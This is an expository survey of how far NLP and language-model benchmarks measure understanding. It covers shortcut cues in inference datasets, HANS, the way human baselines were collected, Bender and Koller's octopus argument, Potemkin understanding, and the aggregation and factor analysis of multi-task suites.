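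Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. The classifier used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the items in MNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label would have scored about 35%.

Poliak and colleagues ran a similar test on ten inference datasets. Their classifier, which saw only the hypotheses, did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, while the best published model, which saw both sentences, scored 80.6%. It did no better than the most common label on the other four, so the fault is common in inference data but not universal.

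These experiments show that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular model uses it. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test items into easy ones, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three leading models got 87.6% of the easy MNLI items right and 64.1% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the clues. The gap supports this, although the hard items may also be harder for other reasons. But the best model must have used the premise as well, because a model that relied only on the same clues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong.

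### Tests on which the shortcut fails

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses a shortcut is to test it on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this for three rules about overlapping words, using a test set they named HANS.

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis built from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
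| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Following these rules would help a model fit MNLI's training data. The first rule gives the right answer for 2,158 items and the wrong one for 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise, which a model could treat as a separate clue.

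HANS has 30,000 items, and the rules give the right answer on half of them. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The models were almost always right on the items where the rules work, but mostly scored below 10% on the rest, where random guessing would score 50%. When the subject and object were swapped, BERT always wrongly predicted entailment, for example that "The judge called the lawyer" entails "The lawyer called the judge".

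People did not show this pattern. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, scoring 75% on the entailed items and 77% on the others, so they found some sentences confusing but were not following the rules. Three linguists averaged 97%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-like sentences to the training data, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models, including BERT, then did very well on HANS. The improvement carried over only partly to sentence types the team had left out of the additions. BERT was therefore able to use word order, but training on MNLI had rarely required it to. BERT's initial failure on HANS is strong evidence against reading a high MNLI score as understanding, but much weaker evidence that a network like BERT could never learn the task properly.

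*UNMASK* (2026), which repeated the test, also shows how little the MNLI score reflects a model's reliance on shortcuts. It describes a method for finding shortcuts and training a model to rely on them less. An ordinary BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS items where the first rule fails. After this training, it scored 83.7% and 54.3%. The new HANS score varied a lot between training runs and is close to chance, but it is still about 45 points higher, while the MNLI score fell by about one point.

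In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao removed a shortcut from the test data. Each item in the task has a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded that nobody could solve the task just by looking at which words and phrases occur.

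BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below people without training. Niven and Kao suspected cue words. For each cue $k$, they counted the number of items $\alpha_k$ in which it appears in one warrant but not the other. They then calculated its coverage and its productivity:

$$\xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{\text{number of these items in which } k \text{ is in the correct warrant}}{\alpha_k},$$

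where $n$ is the total number of items. The strongest cue was "not". In the training data it had a coverage of 0.66 and a productivity of 0.65, so a model that always picked the warrant with "not" would be right in 65% of the cases where it could apply the rule. In the test data the productivity was only 0.52. Someone who used this cue alone, and guessed when it did not apply, would score

$$0.77 \times 0.52 + 0.23 \times 0.5 \approx 0.52,$$

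hardly better than chance. If cues explain BERT's 77%, it must have combined many of them.

When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two candidate assumptions (warrants), without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. Nobody can tell which assumption supports an argument without seeing the argument, so BERT must have scored this well without understanding the arguments. Its best score on the full task was six points higher, which Niven and Kao attribute to further cues in the reasons and claims. But their calculation uses only the best of 20 runs in each condition, and the averages do not follow the same pattern.

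Their second experiment is more convincing. They added a copy of each item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the correct one. For example, the warrant that all other search engines redirect to Google supports the negated claim that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. A model that picks a warrant by its wording will pick the same one in both versions and score 50%. BERT, trained on the original data, now averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

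Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair summary for this model trained on this small dataset of 1,210 items.

Image models take shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues mention a network that recognised monkeys well but labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a person, because guitars in its training pictures usually appeared with people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) tested a more general shortcut by giving a photograph of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People go by the shape and see a cat. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

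The same network design learned to rely on shape when it trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. As with HANS, the models had learned the shortcut because it worked on their training data. Shape and texture nearly always indicate the same object in ordinary photographs, so an ImageNet score cannot show which one a network relies on.

### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Nearly all these results concern models from 2019 or earlier, which learned each task from the benchmark's own training set. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the bamboo-sticks paper, warned against applying such findings too broadly in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He pointed to a well-known 2017 experiment in which a distracting sentence made question-answering systems fail. Later papers kept citing it as evidence about current models, although the systems it tested were older than BERT and newer ones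 did much better. Bowman thinks understating what models can do is harmful too, because it damages researchers' credibility and leaves people unprepared for the dangers that capable systems could pose.

The evidence had started to change by 2020. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on complete MNLI items and removed the premises at test time. BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and XLNet, scored between 35.2% and 35.8%, about the same as always giving the most common label. An older type of network still got 45%. This suggests that the newer models were not answering from the hypothesis alone, but the test is weak. Without a premise, "neutral" is arguably the right answer, and a model that always gave it would appear not to rely on the hypothesis alone, whether or not it normally did.

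Meanwhile, benchmark makers tried to write items without shortcuts. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) used hypotheses that people wrote over three rounds to fool a model. In the last two rounds, a RoBERTa model trained on the new data scored about 43%, and a version given only the hypotheses scored about 42%. Relying on the hypothesis alone worked poorly, but the full model did hardly better, so at that time the benchmark results were not evidence that any model was using the premise.

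Newer inference datasets still contain some of the clues found in older ones. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports results for a rule that guesses the label only from how many words the two sentences share. The rule's F1 score was 57% before the team filtered the items, 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard one.

Overlap also affects the scores of large language models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B did best on the inference datasets whose sentence pairs were most alike. On one set of pairs with metaphors, the two sentences differed by about six characters, and the model scored 95.4%. On the matching literal pairs, which differed by about 24 characters, it scored 88.6%. The paper suggests that overlap may explain the strong results on metaphor. Overlap can explain part of them, but the model's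 score fell only to 88.6% on pairs with much less overlap, a far smaller drop than BERT's on HANS.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, repeated the half-blind classifier experiment for large language models. They took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from single words, pairs of words or measures of readability. Because the benchmarks have different numbers of choices, they measured success with Cohen's kappa,

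$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the classifier's accuracy and $P_e$ the accuracy expected by chance. If chance is 50%, a kappa of 0.2 means 60% accuracy and a kappa of 0.6 means 80%.

The classifiers exceeded 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and exceeded 0.6 on two of these, a test about corporate lobbying and one about spatial inference. Scores on these nine benchmarks therefore need other support before anyone treats them as evidence of reasoning.

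It is less clear that language models use the clues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how 44 models did on items the classifiers got right and items they got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first kind, but none of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons. The models may also have done better on those items because they were easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

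Differences in training are another reason the BERT results may not apply to general-purpose language models. BERT was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled MNLI items, from which it learned that "not" signals contradiction. A general-purpose model usually answers a benchmark's questions without such training, so it can learn the habits of that benchmark's writers only if the items, or very similar ones, were in its training data. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention contamination and training on question-answer data as ways this could happen, but did not investigate either.

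A vision model can become more accurate without coming closer to how people see. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) showed silhouettes of objects to ten people and a range of models, then scored each model against both the true object and the answer most people gave. Models that were better at naming the true object did not necessarily agree more with people.

### How people's scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE were collected

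Shortcuts are one reason to doubt that a model which beats people on a benchmark understands more than they do. Another is how researchers measured human performance. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman estimated it for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They gave crowd workers brief instructions for each task and let them practise on 20 examples with the answers. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority answer counted. The resulting score was 87.1, which they called conservative.

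XLNet passed the human average on GLUE in 2019 with a score of 88.4, and its lead came from one task, QQP, which uses questions from Quora. On the GLUE leaderboard, people have an accuracy of 80.4% and an F1 of 59.5 on QQP, while XLNet has 90.3% and 74.2. On the other eight tasks, people average 89.2 and XLNet 89.1.

People are probably not worse than XLNet at recognising when two questions mean the same thing. Whether "How do I learn Spanish?" duplicates "What is the best way to learn Spanish?" depends on how strictly Quora defines a duplicate, and XLNet had learned that from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, while the crowd workers had seen only 20. Bowman and Dahl's point about the burrito and the sandwich applies here too.

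For SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues took the human scores on four tasks from earlier work and collected the other four with crowd workers. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the workers answered 100 of the 3,245 test items and got 89.0% right, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. DeBERTa scored 90.3 on the whole suite, half a point above the human score of 89.8.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) lists further problems with comparing models to people. People and models often answer different sets of items. Some of the official answers are wrong, which favours models that have learned the same errors from the training set. Papers often do not report who the workers behind the human scores were, what they earned or how much training they had, and a badly paid worker has little reason to try hard. The best of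 many models is also compared with average workers, when it would be fairer to compare it with the best workers.

Using the majority answer of five workers, however, raises the estimates of human performance, because the majority is usually more accurate than any one worker. Human performance also varies with the task and with who does it. Crowd workers from the same population got 92% on MNLI but 76% on HANS, where linguists got 97%. A model that scored 85% on HANS would be superhuman compared with the crowd workers but well below human level compared with the linguists.

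### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller go further than any of these criticisms in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however well it scores. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them,

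$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, which are about something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A model that sees only members of $E$ has no examples of what they are paired with, so in Bender and Koller's view it has nothing from which to learn the relation.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, though it has never seen the things they are about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk well enough, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot invent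 useful advice. It knows how the words "bear" and "stick" are used with other words, but not what they refer to.

Bender and Koller's argument concerns how a system learned, so higher scores do not refute it. They expect that when a system trained on form alone scores highly, its scores depend on accidental patterns in the data, and they cite Niven and Kao's experiment and HANS as examples. In their view, a system would show understanding if it learned from more than form, such as from language together with the scenes it describes, and then succeeded in recovering what speakers mean.

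Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts rather than in a link to an object. For example, people understand the word "unicorn" without having seen one. On this view, text contains a great deal of evidence about meaning because it reflects those relations.

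A more practical position is to judge understanding by behaviour and leave aside the nature of meaning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves a body and experience. It credits language models with substantial abilities to abstract and transfer, but not with human-like understanding. Someone who cares about functional understanding would accept success on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks as evidence for it, including tests like HANS on which shortcuts fail, and would count systematic failures as evidence against it. It is hard to say how wide that range must be, because no one has defined the full set of cases, so Raji and colleagues' objection applies here too.

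The two sides can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about understanding. But the octopus example also predicts that a system trained only on text could not give useful advice about a bear attack, and current models give sensible advice about bears. A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that these models were trained on many accounts of bear attacks, while the octopus had only the conversations of two islanders. The defender then concedes that enough text can replace much of the experience the octopus lacked, at least for giving useful answers. Many current systems also learn from images, people's ratings and the results of running code, so an argument about training on form alone no longer applies to them.

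Some recent evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and language models associate with abstract concepts and found that the models rely much more on other words. The strongest models it tested were still far from the human pattern, and larger models were no closer. But it also found structures inside the models that sometimes matched people better than the models' answers did. These results are evidence that concepts connect to experience differently in models than in people, but they don't establish that the models lack the concepts.

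*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that avoiding the word "understanding" does not work, because people need the concept to decide when to trust an answer. A doctor who uses a language model has to distinguish cases where it has grasped the problem from cases where it has only produced something plausible. Someone who says that models never understand still has to draw that distinction, and will end up reintroducing the concept under another name. This is a good reason to keep investigating, but it changes the question from whether models understand language to which of their successes people can rely on.

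### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether solving tests designed for people shows understanding. Many benchmarks for language models use school and professional exams. An examiner can't check every use of a concept, but does not need to, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

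The paper makes this exact. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

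A person who answers the keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept, but a model may interpret the concept in ways that no person would. If a model answers the keystone correctly but its interpretation $f$ differs from the correct one, $f^*$, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then agreed that the word did not rhyme.

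"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Its formal result shows only that sharing the same possible interpretations is sufficient for a keystone, a set of questions that tests understanding in people, to be valid for models too. It doesn't show that this is necessary, because a model could have misunderstandings no person would have and still fail the exam because of them. To show that an exam is invalid, one has to find a wrong interpretation that passes it.

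To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce new examples, and edit examples to make them fit or not. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks a model fails after defining the concept correctly.

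| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because the paper doubles the error rate for yes/no questions, so that 1 stands for guessing.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, accuses the paper of using this scaling to inflate its numbers. It halves all three rates to 28%, 20% and 20%, which it considers the real figures. But the paper scaled only the classification results, so the last two should stay at 40%. The reply's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition is not a keystone even for people. The paper also has no human baseline. To address the worry that the tasks might be too hard, Mancoridis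 and colleagues give examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make, but such examples can't replace testing people. The reply still accepts that human error rates would probably be lower than 20–30%.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the first objection. In a simulation, they also required a model to classify several examples correctly before counting the keystone as passed, and found only modest improvement. But their criterion for understanding was strict, since a model had to answer ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

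The framework cannot distinguish a slip from a misunderstanding. It treats an interpretation as a fixed function, so any single mistake means that the concept is wrong. Yet people who know what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables.

A second set of experiments tested whether models apply concepts consistently. A model first produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had produced was an example. The two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step before answering. Such inconsistency is good evidence that a model uses a concept unreliably, because measuring it does not require a human baseline or disputed labels.

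In the last experiment, each model wrote and answered new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, then graded its own answers. One question was how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked this as wrong. Such disagreements occurred in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a grader can also miss errors. That holds only if every disagreement reflects a misunderstood concept, but some may come from ambiguous questions or careless counting.

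Bowman's warning also applies to this paper. Its list of documented failures "in large language models" cites work from 2003, 2010 and 2015, before any such model existed. The models the paper tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now several generations old, so its rates should not be quoted as facts about 2026 models.

Two studies from 2026 found related gaps, though their results varied more between tests. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models notice when a term appears in the wrong context but do not reliably judge whether a definition is correct, and sometimes reject correct ones. If that holds more widely, even a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than Mancoridis and colleagues assumed.

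*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's actions. On a benchmark called SimpleToM, a Llama model recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about actions correctly. Across models, the gap on SimpleToM ranged from 21 to 72 points. On a second benchmark, OpenToM, it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better on the questions about actions. Some of the interventions tested recovered part of the lost accuracy. A model that improves this way had the information but was not using it, and a single score for "theory of mind" would not show this.

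## Whether many tasks together measure general ability

People often respond to complaints that a test is too narrow by adding more tests. A model that does well on film reviews may have learned a trick, but that explanation is less plausible if the model also does well on law exams, geometry and programming. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, covers 57 subjects, and the BIG-Bench and HELM suites together contain hundreds of tasks. Raji and colleagues objected that no number of tasks can cover an ability that nobody has defined. Their objection does not rule out the more modest claim that the average of many imperfect tests is a better guide to an ability than any one of them.

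Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, defends this claim with the law of large numbers. Any one mathematics benchmark may have leaked answers or wrong labels, but there are many such benchmarks, and their faults should partly cancel out. How far they do depends on whether the benchmarks have the same faults. If each of $n$ tests has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two tests have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

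$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If the tests' errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), averaging 50 tests reduces the typical error to 14% of a single test's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 56%, and adding more tests cannot bring it below about 55%. Benchmarks do share faults, because many reuse the same older datasets and exams and ask questions in the same format.

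### How an average depends on its weights

A suite's score for model $i$ is usually a weighted average of its scores $s_{ij}$ on the $n$ tasks:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\, s_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j = 1 .$$

GLUE sets every weight $w_j$ to $1/9$. Equal weights are as much a choice as any others. In this invented example, three models are each scored on three tests.

| Model | Reading | Maths | Coding | Equal weights | Maths counts double | Coding counts double |
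|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 60 | **70.0** | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 62 | 69.0 | **73.0** | 67.3 |
| C | 65 | 62 | 80 | 69.0 | 67.3 | **71.8** |

Each model ranks first under one set of weights, although the models' answers are the same in every column. Someone who needs a programming assistant has a reason to prefer the weights in the last column, but there is no such reason to prefer any of the three sets when judging which model is the most capable in general.

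Designers also weight skills unintentionally through the number of tests they include for each. Including two maths tests instead of one counts maths twice. Four of GLUE's nine tasks test inference, so inference makes up 44% of the score.

A task on which models differ widely also has more influence than its official weight suggests. If scores range from 40 to 90 on one task and from 88 to 90 on another, the first practically decides the ranking. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case from a suite of Atari video games. Programs score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few games, such as Atlantis, and these games dominate the mean. Many researchers therefore report the median instead, but the median ranks the programs in a different order.

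Averaging also assumes that a percentage point is worth the same on every dataset. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher, disputed this in 2012 using two datasets the field had studied for decades, one of irises and one of mushrooms. An accuracy of 80% might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, but anyone deciding which mushrooms to eat needs 99% or more. The sum of the two accuracies has no clear meaning. Raji and colleagues recount that Wagstaff also doubted that work on these datasets had helped anyone who studies plants or fungi.

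Percentage points can differ in value even within one dataset, since a point gained near 100% removes a much larger share of the remaining errors than a point gained at a lower score. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the share of tasks completed can loosely rank models, but rejects conclusions about the size of a gap, such as "we're more than halfway to superhuman coding skills", because nothing guarantees that the score is proportional to skill.

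### Rankings that change with the tasks

Dehghani and colleagues measured how much the choice of tasks affects model rankings. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the ranking for different subsets of the tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Most of these models were variants of a single design, so many were probably close enough in quality that their order changed easily. Models of very different quality would change places less often. But people most often use a leaderboard to choose between models of similar quality.

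The team found more serious disagreement in VTAB, a suite of 19 visual tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene, such as how many objects it contains. Of the 32 models tested, a different one ranked first in each group. Rankings on single tasks had an average correlation of only about 0.60 with the ranking on the whole suite. For one task, judging distance in simple computer-drawn scenes, the correlation was negative, so models with a better overall score tended to do worse on it.

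### Suites as elections

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a suite to an election in which the models are candidates and the tasks are voters. Each task ranks the models, and the suite must combine the rankings into one. Economists and political scientists have long studied this problem as social choice theory.

HELM and several other suites rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. This avoids adding up percentage points whose value differs between tasks. Zhang and Hardt show a problem with win rate using nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, to which they then add a fourth, S.

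| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with 10 wins each, and R has 7. With S included, Q has 19 wins, P has 16, S has 10 and R has 9. (The paper prints 17 for P, which doesn't affect the order.) Adding S, which loses to Q on all nine tasks, puts Q ahead of P, even though the order of P, Q and R on each task hasn't changed.

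Comparing the models in pairs and counting which one wins more tasks does not work either. P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. Each model loses to another on most tasks, so the comparisons do not identify a best model.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that difficulties of this kind are unavoidable. When there are at least three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one coherent ranking and also meet these conditions:

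- No single voter always decides the result.
- If every voter prefers P to Q, the final ranking puts P above Q.
- The final order of P and Q depends only on how the voters order P and Q.

Win rate fails the third condition. A plain average of scores meets it, because adding S to a suite leaves the averages of P and Q unchanged. The theorem does not rule out averaging, because an average uses the size of the gaps between scores, but Wagstaff objects that these gaps are not comparable across datasets.

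Zhang and Hardt therefore devised a different test for suites that use averages. Suppose somebody replaces some of a task's correct labels with random ones. All the models move towards the score for guessing, but their expected order on that task stays the same. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the labels on task $j$ survives and guessing scores $p_j$, the new score is

$$s'_{ij} = \alpha_j\, s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)\, p_j .$$

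The second term is the same for every model, so it cannot affect the overall ranking. The noise therefore has the same effect as giving task $j$ a smaller weight. Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise levels that would change the overall ranking most, and compared the result with how much the tasks already disagreed.

| Suite | Disagreement between tasks (0 = none, 1 = random) | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move, as a share of the maximum |
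|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

OpenLLM is a public leaderboard with six varied tasks, including science questions and maths problems. On GLUE, one of the 87 models moved about 62 places, or 72% of the ranking. The more the tasks disagreed, the larger the share of model pairs that tended to change order (correlation 0.96).

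This relationship is partly arithmetic, because if all the tasks rank the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change that order. Zhang and Hardt also looked for the worst case by letting a task lose 99% or more of its correct labels, a far larger disturbance than most designers would cause. But even when every task kept at least 10% of its labels, the largest move was between 18% and 71% of the maximum, depending on the suite.

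This is a problem for the argument that a benchmark can avoid being narrow by including many tasks. When the tasks rank models differently, the suite covers more kinds of skill, but the winner depends heavily on how the tasks are weighted. The winner is stable when the tasks agree, but then the suite is close to being a single test repeated many times. Zhang and Hardt split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 20 "tasks" and found a very stable ranking, as expected from other tests of ImageNet, but those tasks do not make a broad suite.

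Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, including disorderly ones that seldom occur in practice. Their study treats metrics such as accuracy and speed, rather than tasks, as the voters. They still find the problems that the theory predicts. On MMLU's formal logic questions, a majority of three metrics ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. By searching through sets of three metrics, they found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

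Across all combinations of models, metrics and subjects they tested, however, majority voting gave a coherent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The rate was 100% for three measures of accuracy and 80.84% for one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. One sufficient condition for coherence is that the models can be arranged along a line so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance on either side. Combining rankings is therefore safest when the metrics or tasks behind them measure much the same thing. Judging whether a suite's tasks do so requires examining how their scores are related.

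### Scores that rise together

The best evidence that suites measure something general is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people's test results early in the twentieth century and developed factor analysis to study it. Researchers use this method to look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between many tests.

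With one factor, the model is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j\, g_i + \varepsilon_{ij} .$$

$x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the average score on that benchmark. The common factor $g_i$ has one value for each model. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly scores on the benchmark depend on the factor, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else, including chance and any skill that only this benchmark requires.

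If the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the leftover parts are uncorrelated with one another and with the factor, the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j \lambda_k$. For example, if a reading test, a maths test and a coding test have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlations should be 0.72 for reading and maths, 0.63 for reading and coding, and 0.56 for maths and coding. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to find loadings that reproduce them. With three tests, they can often find loadings that fit exactly, but with dozens of tests, one factor may fit badly and they then need more factors.

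Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of various language models on HELM tasks. They needed three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. This is evidence against a single general ability, which could not improve and worsen at the same time. Because three factors were enough, a few well-chosen tasks might reveal most of what a much larger suite would.

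Larger models also scored higher, particularly on the comprehension factor. Kearns thinks that size is a much bigger problem for this kind of analysis than earlier researchers assumed. Among children aged 5 to 15, for example, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size all rise together, and the factor that best explains the correlations is mostly age. A leaderboard of both small and very large models is a similar mixture. Kearns argues that size predicts scores so well that the factor researchers extract is in effect an estimate of a model's parameter count.

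Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In a simplified form with only one ability $\theta$ and scores measured from their average,

$$\theta_i = \beta \log N_i + u_i, \qquad x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of parameters and $u_i$ is the part of the model's ability that its size does not predict. Two models of equal size can therefore differ in ability, and a model's score can differ from what its ability would predict.

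Kearns fitted the full version, which has several abilities, to results from the OpenLLM leaderboard. This version explained the scores more simply than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size. This is good evidence that analysts should separate size from ability. But it comes from one leaderboard, and a dimension that improves predictions may not be the ability its label suggests.

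Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the idea of a common dimension to practical use. Companies test their models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The index deals with both problems by fitting one capability $C_i$ for each model, along with a difficulty $D_j$ and a slope $a_j$ for each benchmark:

$$\text{expected score}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j (C_i - D_j)}} .$$

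The index can then place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmark, provided other models link their benchmarks. This makes it useful for tracking progress over several years. But the formula assumes a single dimension, so a rising index is not additional evidence that models have one general ability. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at reading would get a middling value that describes neither skill.

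### What a common factor could be

A common factor is a summary of correlations, and at least four things could produce it.

| Possible source | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Scale | The correlations mostly disappear among models of the same size and with the same amount of training. |
| Shared training data | They shrink once every model has had the same practice on each kind of task, and the questions are new to all of them. |
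| Shared test format | Multiple-choice tests in maths and law correlate more strongly than multiple-choice and written tests in maths. |
| General ability | The correlations survive all these checks, and the factor predicts success on kinds of task that nobody used to calculate it. |

The explanations are compatible. Older children are better at arithmetic, and larger models may have more of some general ability, so a factor linked to size can still be real. But correlations across models of different sizes cannot show whether one ability grows with scale or many separate ones happen to grow at the same time. Comparing models of equal size would help distinguish these possibilities. A better test would be to train a model further in one subject and see whether its results improve in unrelated ones.

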